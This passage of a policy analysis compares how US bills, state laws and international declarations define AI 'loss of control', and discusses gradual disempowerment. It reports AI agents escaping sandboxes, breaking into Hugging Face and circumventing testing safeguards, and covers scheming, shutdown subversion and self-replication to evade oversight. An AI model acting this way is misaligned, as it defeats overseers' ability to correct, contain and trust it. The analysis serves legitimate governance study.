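These incident reports may reveal little about causes. A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. Unlike the EU's code, the law does not require an analysis of root causes. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend whether to update the definitions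 of the models and developers covered, but the law does not require it to define "loss of control".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. New York gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

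Under the June version, but not in California, a safety incident could consist of a model acting on its own, other than at a user's request, if this provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An agent that opened a cloud computing account nobody had asked for might have met this test without deceiving or injuring anyone. The trigger was still a behaviour, but it could appear much earlier in a loss of control than an injury would.

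### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On the day California enacted its law, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. Its definition of loss of control is the longest in these American texts and lists seven alternatives, any one of which satisfies it.

Three of the alternatives are outcomes in which the system departs from what people wanted. It behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming", deviates from established rules, or operates beyond its intended scope. These outcomes can be trivial. A chatbot that makes a joke after its operator told it to be formal has behaved contrary to its instruction. "Programming" is also an awkward word for systems whose behaviour comes mostly from training, because nobody wrote down the behaviour they could depart from.

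Two more alternatives describe a system that resists control, either by altering its safety constraints without authorisation or by subverting oversight or shutdown. The last is a catch-all for behaviour so unpredictable that it harms humanity, and is the only alternative that mentions harm.

The remaining alternative names a cause, misalignment. It applies when a system "pursues goals that are different from those intended" by its designers or operators. It seems to cover both a badly chosen objective, like the hospital agent's score, and a good one that the system learned badly. To apply it, an evaluator would have to infer the system's goal from its behaviour. The other six alternatives only require comparing what the system did with what people told or expected it to do.

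Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines "scheming behavior" separately from loss of control, as behaviour to deceive designers or operators, for instance by hiding capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism. This overlaps with the clause on subverting shutdown in the definition of loss of control. The bill counts both as types of "adverse AI incident", along with a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. That erosion is the closest the bill comes to gradual disempowerment, but the bill lists it separately from loss of control.

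The bill uses this broad definition mainly to determine what the government should study. The definition would be unworkable if every case led to a fine. The Department of Energy would set up an evaluation programme within 90 days of enactment and collect data on how likely each advanced system is to cause an adverse incident. The programme would use classified tests, expert red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and, where feasible, independent blind evaluations. It would also recommend containment protocols and contingency plans. Developers would have to provide information on request, which could include training data and model weights.

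Under the bill, no developer could release an advanced system without taking part in testing, and the fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day. The bill does not require systems to pass the tests, so a company that cooperated could still release a model that subverted its shutdown mechanism in every test.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation. The bill defines superintelligence partly by a potential ability to modify itself in ways that could circumvent human control, so the danger comes from a capability and doesn't require the AI to have a wrong goal.

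In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute concerned with extinction risk, calls the bill "an exciting step" with a few small issues. In mid-2026, the bill tracker LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action since the bill was referred to committee on the day it was introduced.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in late 2026 is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Republican Jay Obernolte introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July with five original co-sponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

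The bill copies much of California's wording, including the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the phrase about evading control. One important change is that a critical safety incident includes "Loss of control of such model", whether or not anyone is hurt. Unauthorised access to model weights also becomes reportable without an injury. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred.

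But the bill does not define loss of control either, and the meaning matters much more without the injury requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes the phrase to cover any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. A company's lawyer could cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which control must be extremely costly or impossible to regain, and argue that a sandbox escape ended by an engineer the same afternoon does not count. Companies would file many reports under the first reading and almost none under the second. The first reading fits the bill's wording better, because the bill separately uses the phrase "evading control", which does not imply permanence. A definition would still be safer than letting the companies that have to report choose the reading.

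Besides disclosure, the bill would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would assess at least every six months whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, both for internal use and for released models.

Safeguards are "adequate" here if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes if its expected benefits exceed $1 billion. Nobody can credibly estimate the probability of a permanent loss of control or the damage it would cause, so the result would depend almost entirely on the assessor's assumptions.

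*FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that if an assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the developer receives it.

*Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. This is partly right, because a sandbox escape that threatened no mass harm would lead to a report but no emergency order. But the trigger for an order, an imminent catastrophic risk, is looser than the objection suggests. The bill defines it as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of mass harm. Read literally, this definition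 requires the chance to exist now, but the harm could be years away. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning and require the harm to be close.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, sought to add model containment language to the bill, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. This language would cover the environment in which a model runs, which the definitions barely mention. He wanted the committee to take up the bill in September. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill will both lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

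### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a company spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals in the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) had issued in June.

Under Anthropic's proposed bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's law. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) lists the three sources of risk that would qualify: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or "the model evading its developer's controls". As in the FRONTIER Act, the definition describes an escape without explaining it. Reuters' summary of the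 clause mentions only the developer, whereas Californian legislators also included the user. The clause might therefore not cover a business that lost control of an agent it had bought.

The larger difference is that a federal court would decide whether to block a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition the court and make its own detailed case. The judge would not have to defer to the department or to the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the legal expert Charlie Bullock expects them to compete by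 offering cheap and undemanding audits.

Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failure and automated AI research. The last two bear directly on loss of control, and Subramanyam wanted to add containment to the House bill. Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California and New York, so whichever definition Congress adopted would largely replace the existing ones. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

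*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had promised to rewrite part of the bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. He wanted judges to be able to act quickly, as they can against urgent workplace dangers, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied that workplace dangers are a poor comparison because a loss of control over the future could be permanent. He wanted the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards. He thought it had already done so with Fable 5, but in an improvised way that damaged relations with allies.

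Mowshowitz has the better argument when a model might copy itself beyond reach, because a court order a week later would achieve little. Cimino's concern about abuse is still reasonable after the June restrictions, but a short emergency order with rapid court review would address much of it.

| Text | How loss of control appears | When a report is due | What allows the government to stop a model |
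|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Evading the developer's or user's control; "loss of control" undefined | After death or bodily injury, or after certain deception | No such power |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Seven alternatives, one of them a divergent goal | Developer supplies information on request | Developer's failure to take part in testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Evading the developer's or user's control; "loss of control" undefined | After any loss of control | Commerce Secretary's finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
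| Anthropic's draft | Evading the developer's controls | After an evaluator finds an imminent listed risk | Federal court order |

### Conduct or cause

The best reason to define loss of control by conduct is that a court can establish conduct. A court can use logs to establish that a model disabled its monitoring at a certain time, but it would be much harder to establish that the model did so because of a goal it acquired in training, and expert witnesses would disagree. If liability depended on misalignment, a company could defend itself by arguing that its model had merely malfunctioned. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) makes the related point that a test a court can enforce is far more useful than voluntary principles, though he doubts that regulated companies should write it. Legislators can also agree that an escaped model is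 a problem even if they disagree about whether AI could ever have goals.

Conduct is not fully separate from cause, however, because "evade", "deceive" and "subvert" are verbs that people normally use for deliberate acts. If an engineer leaves a network connection open and a model uses it to download a file, it is unclear whether the model has evaded control or just used what was available. The EU's code avoids part of this problem by defining deception by the false beliefs it produces, which an investigator can check without deciding what the model intended. Neither California's law nor the FRONTIER Act defines deceptive techniques.

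Another weakness of definitions based on harm is that they apply late. By the time an escaped model has injured someone, it may have copied itself to machines that its developer cannot reach. The FRONTIER Act addresses this in its reporting rules by not requiring an injury, but its emergency powers still depend on a threat of mass harm.

The definitions of catastrophic risk in California's law and the FRONTIER Act also do not cover slow loss of control, because they require a "single incident". If a hospital's staff gradually forget how to buy supplies without their AI agent, there is no incident to report, even if the same thing happens in thousands of organisations across the economy. Lower thresholds would not help, because no model has evaded anyone in these cases. Legislators would need a different kind of measure, such as a regular check that essential services can still run without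 AI.

Even where conduct is the right trigger for an incident report, regulators could ask about causes afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department issue regulations requiring additional information in these reports. The department could use that power to ask why a model escaped, including whether the cause was its training objective, its permissions or a security lapse.

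## Political declarations and short national guidelines

Since 2023, heads of government have called for human control of AI in very similar words, but they usually only hint in a passing phrase at how they think people would lose it. Unlike American legislators, they often don't even describe what a model would do as it escaped control.

### The Hiroshima code

The G7 finished a code of conduct for AI developers in the same week as the Bletchley summit, and its leaders welcomed the code in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023). The code, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), contains eleven voluntary actions. Under the first, on testing, developers should pay attention to seven risks, including the risk of models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'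 or training other models".

That is nearly the whole entry. It does not explain what would cause the behaviour or why it would be dangerous. Engineers copy models every day, and companies routinely use one model to produce training data for another. Copying threatens control only if a model does it without permission or if people can't find and delete the copies, and the G7 included neither condition. The code also does not mention a model's goals or how to shut one down.

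The G7 code also asks developers to share information about "attempts by AI actors to circumvent safeguards". By "AI actors", the G7 most likely meant humans. The code builds on the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which use the term for the people and organisations that build or run AI systems. A reader in 2026 could mistake the phrase for a description of agents breaking out of a test.

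*G7 warns of AI self-replication risk*, an article from the Australian Computer Society, calls the G7's warnings about self-replication and weapons a "tacit endorsement" of the view that AI may threaten humanity's existence. That interpretation goes well beyond the G7's brief wording, since ordinary computer worms also replicate themselves. The G7's entry on chain reactions does describe the scale of a disaster, but its largest examples are an entire city, field of activity or community.

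The code describes the measures more specifically than the risk. It asks developers to have both their own staff and outsiders test their models, in secure environments and at several stages. It also asks them to publish a transparency report for each significant release, monitor models after release, and share information on incidents. The governments promised only to develop proposals for monitoring whether developers comply, and they let each jurisdiction carry out the code in its own way. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the code as closely aligned with the members' existing policies. That alignment made the code easy to accept, and it also meant that the code asked little new of the G7 governments.

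### Evading oversight at Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 produced a leaders' declaration, an annex and a ministerial statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) names ten countries and the European Union as parties. The same governments agreed to the annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), which affirms the importance of coordinating research.

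The third document, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), discusses loss of control. Its wider group of signatories included India, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. The ministers warned of models that could "evade human oversight" through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception, or autonomous replication and adaptation", as quoted in Dawn's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at summit*.

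The ministers' wording is clearer than the Hiroshima wording because it explains why self-replication matters: a model could use it to escape oversight. But the ministers listed only methods, without explaining why a model would want to use them or why training might produce one that did. Their phrasing is close to that of President Biden's executive order of the previous October, and the United States signed the ministers' text.

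The main promise was that countries would agree on thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they would decide together when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without measures to reduce them. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* adds that ministers promised compatible risk management frameworks and credible external evaluations. A shared threshold would have constrained developers, because they could no longer choose their own. Nearly two years later, however, the 2026 International AI Safety Report could not specify such a threshold, and the EU still lets companies define their own risk tiers.

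### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

At the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China's president, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "ensure that AI is always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Full text*, English version released by the state news agency Xinhua). In the same sentence, he recommended laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and mentioned preventing "abuses and malicious use". Misuse is the only danger he named there, and a misused model is usually still under someone's control.

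Two other passages come closer to suggesting a cause. Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines". In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）*, he asked how humans should live with machines once they "begin to think" (开始思考). He did not use TC260's term for self-awareness, and a rhetorical question is weak evidence of a theory. Near the end of the speech, he said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control (防范失控) must improve. This implies that control could be lost because the technology advances faster than regulators do.

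Xi's most concrete promises did not concern control. Over five years, China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up AI cooperation centres with six regional and international groups, and help 30 countries use a weather warning system. Right after the line on human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, presumably a reference to American restrictions on technology exports. Human control was one of several messages he had for a diplomatic audience.

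The speech still seems to have had an effect at home. In September, TC260 repeated his list of safeguards almost word for word in version 3.0 of its framework. The Straits Times also reports that Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

Two months after Xi's speech, the leaders of Norway and Finland published a two-page paper, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its central demand is that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" (quoted in Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, 2026). More than 20 leaders supported the call.

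Unlike the other declarations, this one opens with events that had already happened. It refers to capable AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities, most likely an allusion to that summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not explain what caused this behaviour. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports a further worry, similar to Xi's, that development could outpace people's ability to control the technology.

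According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders also asked for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models. The call itself does not require companies anywhere to test their models.

### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a similar appeal on 30 November 2026. Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. His core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

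Burnham was more specific than Xi about the cause. He warned of a tipping point at which "AI can improve itself without human direction" in ways that people might not fully understand or be able to control. His explanation, like the EU code's entry on AI that creates or improves AI, does not depend on the AI wanting power.

The AI Security Institute (2026), the government's own testing body, had given Burnham a further reason the day before. In a letter quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), it told him that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. A model that fails to do so is misaligned, and misalignment makes self-improvement more dangerous. As an invented example, if each model had a 95% chance of designing a successor that still did what its developers wanted, and nobody corrected the failures, the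 chance that all ten steps in a row went well would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A small chance of failure at each step could therefore add up once people stop checking. The institute also pointed out that companies already use AI to develop new models.

Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
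- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The institute says nobody yet knows how to guarantee what the first guardrail calls for. None of the four guardrails limits self-improvement, for example by requiring a person to approve each new model an AI designs. The other three would be valuable for helping people notice a problem, but a company could follow them while automating all its research.

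Burnham also promised that the institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's Miami summit, and he offered its expertise to other countries and AI companies. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", so the standards will have to rely partly on methods that the institute does not fully trust.

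### Is the vagueness useful?

Diplomats can defend this vagueness as necessary for agreement. Xi is concerned about speed, the September leaders about systems that get around safeguards, and Burnham about AI that builds AI, but all of them could sign a sentence saying that humans must keep control. To name a single cause, negotiators would first have to settle a question that divides scientists. A vague sentence can also lead to something more definite, as when the Bletchley governments started the International AI Safety Report.

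Burnham seems to be counting on this. According to a Politico analysis reported by the Greek news site Enikos, Britain hopes that four general principles can reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions, and that agreement on technical standards will follow. The model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to rally rich countries behind stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The comparison is a little generous to the compact, because by then the crash had already happened and governments could see what had failed.

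Countries probably don't sign these declarations because the texts leave out the cause. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, but MLex (2024) noted that it attended the Seoul ministerial meeting without joining the agreements. The Seoul text was more specific about the danger, but that was probably not why China stayed out, because four months later the Chinese standards committee TC260 published its "self-aware" warning, which is more alarming than anything the ministers wrote. China may have objected to the promised thresholds, or to joining a process led by other countries.

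American policy also suggests that governments object more to remedies than to explanations. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, reports that Washington planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies. That plan conflicts with the UN-backed institution in the September call, but not with Burnham's four guardrails, which require no new body.

Critics see the same vagueness as a way to avoid commitment. After world leaders discussed AI at the UN in September, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for coordination but said the situation required practical solutions, in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. Britain's approach partly supports this criticism. The government will seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight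 at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for a non-binding agreement would then delay a law that could impose obligations on companies.

The diplomats and the critics are largely talking about different omissions, and the lack of binding measures is a more serious weakness in these declarations than the lack of a causal explanation. California's law requires reports of certain conduct without explaining its cause, while the EU's code of practice describes causes in detail but is voluntary. G20 members could therefore disagree about why models escape and still agree that developers must report any escape from a test environment within three days. Burnham's guardrail on incidents would become such a rule if it included a deadline and an enforcement agency.

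### What a declaration reveals about a government

A declaration shows what a government is willing to say in public and have quoted back to it, but it is much weaker evidence of what the government believes would cause a loss of control. Burnham had a four-page letter from his own experts, but his four guardrails do not mention that there is no known way to keep models acting as their developers intend. China had two editions of a detailed framework when Xi spoke, but his speech included little of that detail. The documents each government's specialists wrote are better evidence of its theory.

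Declarations also go out of date when governments or their priorities change. The United States agreed to the Seoul statements under Biden, but two years later the Trump administration was lobbying against new oversight bodies. Burnham's views changed within months. Enikos reports that Burnham at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister, and that he called it "unthinkable" how much weight the issue had gained during his four months in office.

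## Gradual disempowerment and where official texts place it

The leaders who promised in 2026 to keep AI under human control were mostly worried about systems that get round safeguards or improve faster than people can follow. But people could also lose control to AI that works exactly as intended. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed version of this argument. In the earlier example, hospital staff lose a skill when they forget how to order supplies. The paper argues that people could also lose leverage. Institutions have had to treat people tolerably well partly because they could not function without them, and AI may remove that need.

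### From needing people to not needing them

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them in line deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems run on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
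4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the others.
6. If the losses build up together, people may become permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. A government that ruins its citizens loses tax revenue, and one that orders soldiers to fire on a crowd relies on them to obey. Employers need workers, who can quit or strike. Even ideas have spread only through people, which limited how much an idea could harm those who held it and still spread. Nobody designed these limits as safeguards, and they are easy to overlook because every society has had them.

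Competition might lead people to give up control over decisions. A company that involves a person in every decision has higher costs and moves more slowly than a rival that doesn't, and a country that limits its use of AI may fall behind its neighbours. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the same pressure inside institutions, which come to see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and rationally remove it.

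In this argument, institutions become misaligned, though the AI systems inside them may be perfectly obedient. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* says the danger would remain even if developers stopped AI systems from seeking power or scheming. Official texts that give "misalignment" as a cause almost always use the word for a fault in a model, and fixing that fault would not stop this process.

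### A benefits agency where nothing goes wrong

Suppose an agency decides a million disability claims a year with 1,000 caseworkers. It first uses AI to summarise files. Then it lets the system approve easy claims, and audits find that the system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did. A few years later the system also refuses claims, and the caseworkers hear only appeals. Eventually the system drafts the appeal decisions too. The caseworkers sign nearly all of them, because when they overrule the system, later audits usually find that the system was right.

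By then the agency employs 20 caseworkers. If each can check 1,000 files a year, together they check 2% of the claims. Every step saved money, cut errors and shortened the queue, and a minister who refused any of them would have had to defend longer waits.

Suppose a government wants to save money quietly and tells the agency to decide every doubtful case against the claimant, which changes the result for one claim in 200. In the old agency, 1,000 people would have had to carry out the instruction, and some would have stalled or told a newspaper. In the new one, an official only has to change a setting. The remaining caseworkers would see the files of about 100 of the 5,000 people affected, and each refusal would look defensible on its own.

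At this stage the claimants and caseworkers have lost influence, but the ministers have gained it, so humanity as a whole has not lost control. For that to happen, the ministers would have to lose influence in the same way. AI systems would forecast the budget, draft the options and predict how voters will react, until ministers signed what they were given, much as the caseworkers did. This second stage is less certain than the first, since ministers have far more reason than caseworkers to protect their own power, and nobody can lay them off to save money.

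### Ownership, votes and law

A critic could accept all of this and still think that people will stay in charge. People who own shares in AI companies, directly or through pension funds, can live on the profits. As long as people keep the vote, they can also tax those profits and redistribute them, and courts can enforce the result. Retired people in many democracies already do little paid work, yet politicians work hard to win their votes.

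Kulveit and colleagues reply that these protections depend on institutions that are changing too. Shares are worth something only if courts and police enforce the owner's rights. Redistribution makes people depend on the state for their income when it needs them least. Under checks and balances, one branch of government can't do much to restrain another if both are changing in the same way.

Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens' taxes less, and many of them are autocratic. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive when citizens lose financial leverage, if those institutions are strong beforehand. Norway is only a partial test because it still needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army. Pensioners are a limited example too, since their countries run on other people's work. The critic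 therefore has good reason to think the slide is not inevitable, and a good case for securing ownership and voting rights early, but history can't show how well those rights would hold up by themselves.

Reducing competition might not be enough either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI system with no rivals and no wrong goal could also lead to disempowerment. In its scenario, the system's task is to look after people's welfare, and people keep the formal right to overrule it. If the welfare score gives little weight to whether people can still use that right in practice, the system can reasonably let them lose that ability. The reasoning resembles the off-switch arithmetic in the first section. If it is correct, a treaty that slowed the race between companies or countries would remove one route to disempowerment but not this one.

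### Would people notice?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that societies would slide into gradual disempowerment without resistance. He points out that these scenarios include only feedback loops that make matters worse. Historically, people have reacted to new technologies based on what they believed those technologies would do to them, sometimes well before the effects arrived. In a bank run, similarly, customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money, which makes it fail. Jedlička expects the prospect of very advanced AI to set off protest, counter-protest and sharp differences between countries, a break he calls a "social singularity".

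This objection concerns the word "gradual" more than the danger. A society that foresaw the process might stop it or become bitterly divided over it.

The reply to Jedlička is that people must be able to act on what they notice, and workers can't exert pressure by striking if nobody needs their work. A government that wanted to reverse course would have to accept a poorer economy than its rivals and rebuild skills that had disappeared. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not even notice small decreases in human control of military systems until they have already ceded their authority.

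Recent American lawmaking partly supports Jedlička. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report*, US legislatures considered around 100 bills on chatbots in 2026 and 16 became law, after journalists and researchers had drawn attention to emotional dependence, delusions and suicides. Societies can evidently react to AI within a year or two. But those harms had victims whom reporters could interview, whereas the benefits agency has shorter queues and fewer errors, and most people would be glad of the change for several years. Jedlička is probably right about mass unemployment, which would be obvious, but less convincing about handovers that people welcome.

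### Human autonomy in the scientific assessments

The 2026 International AI Safety Report treats human autonomy separately from loss of control. It groups autonomy with effects on work, as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* describes. The Report defines autonomy as a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. This definition does not cover people's collective ability to direct an institution, so someone could have full autonomy in this sense and still have no influence over a benefits agency.

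The evidence for the chapter is stronger than the evidence for the larger argument. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began using AI support. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels, and they were less likely to correct errors when a correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Both results are relevant to the caseworkers, who must remain able to spot mistakes and willing to act on them. A survey of 666 people linked heavier AI use to weaker critical thinking, but it is less informative because people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

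*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for similar effects in ordinary use. It examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that a user might come away with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The paper did not treat deferring to an AI as a problem in itself, which seems right, because people defer to doctors without losing control of their lives. The connection to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is indirect. If teams of people and AI outcompeted people working alone, even though the teams' work departed from human values, important work would gradually move to those teams.

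The weakest part of the argument is the claim that such effects add up. The 2026 Report acknowledges the concern that people with poorer judgement will oversee AI less well, and that many small losses of autonomy could cross a threshold and affect society as a whole. It calls these possibilities "highly speculative" and notes that there is a lack of methods for detecting or measuring them. The evidence on jobs is mixed. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but other studies found less demand for younger workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

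Other assessments divide the subject differently. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) groups autonomy with cultural and individual flourishing and with child safety, which makes autonomy sound like a matter of personal well-being. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a separate heading for AI's downstream effects but, like the British discussion paper of 2023, counts a slow handover as loss of control. That classification was in an official paper before the first International Report, and later assessments differ on whether to keep it.

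### Labour and dependence in China's framework

In version 2.0 of its framework, the Chinese standards committee TC260 came close to the second and third steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It warned, in the translation Jiang quotes, that as capital, technology and data gain primacy in the economy, "the value of labor is weakened" and demand for traditional labour falls markedly. Sheehan and Singer note that version 1.0 referred only briefly and ambiguously to changing views of employment.

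TC260 presented the falling value of labour as a problem of employment and economic order, and did not ask what happens to workers' influence as a result. A worker who lost a job but received a generous pension would count as a success by TC260's standard, even though Kulveit and colleagues would say the worker had lost leverage.

In similar entries on dependence, TC260 warned that people who rely on AI tools may lose their ability to learn, do research and create independently, and that users of humanlike products may form an emotional dependence that "shapes their behavior". Both would weaken people's ability or desire to supervise AI. But TC260 mentioned a contest for control only in its separate sentence on self-aware AI, and its circuit breakers and one-click controls are suited to a machine that misbehaves. They would be useless in the benefits agency, because shutting off the AI would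 stop a million people's payments.

Together, the entries in TC260's framework cover most of the disempowerment argument, in which labour loses value, people lose skills, and attachments to AI affect what they choose. TC260 did not connect these entries, so the framework does not present a theory of slow loss of control.

### What the law covers

No law in force described in the earlier sections treats gradual disempowerment as loss of control. California's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, and the EU's voluntary code lists only sources of risk that concern the model.

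Some laws regulate parts of this process under other names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a benefit claim. Regulators do not accept a token signature as human involvement, but it is less clear how to classify a caseworker who signs in good faith because the system is usually right. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, to be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the output. Lawmakers wrote both provisions to protect individuals from bad decisions, so an agency could comply with them in every case while the public's influence over it shrank.

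China has gone furthest in regulating dependence on AI, but only for companion chatbots. William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI* describes draft rules that would have required providers to remind users they were talking to an AI when signs of excessive dependence appeared, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* reports that the final version covers only "sustained emotional interaction services" and excludes customer service and question-answering tools, so it does not cover reliance on AI at work. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* calls this practice of writing one narrow rule per technology a "small-incision" approach. It lets regulators act quickly, but it is poorly suited to a risk that builds up from many harmless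 uses.

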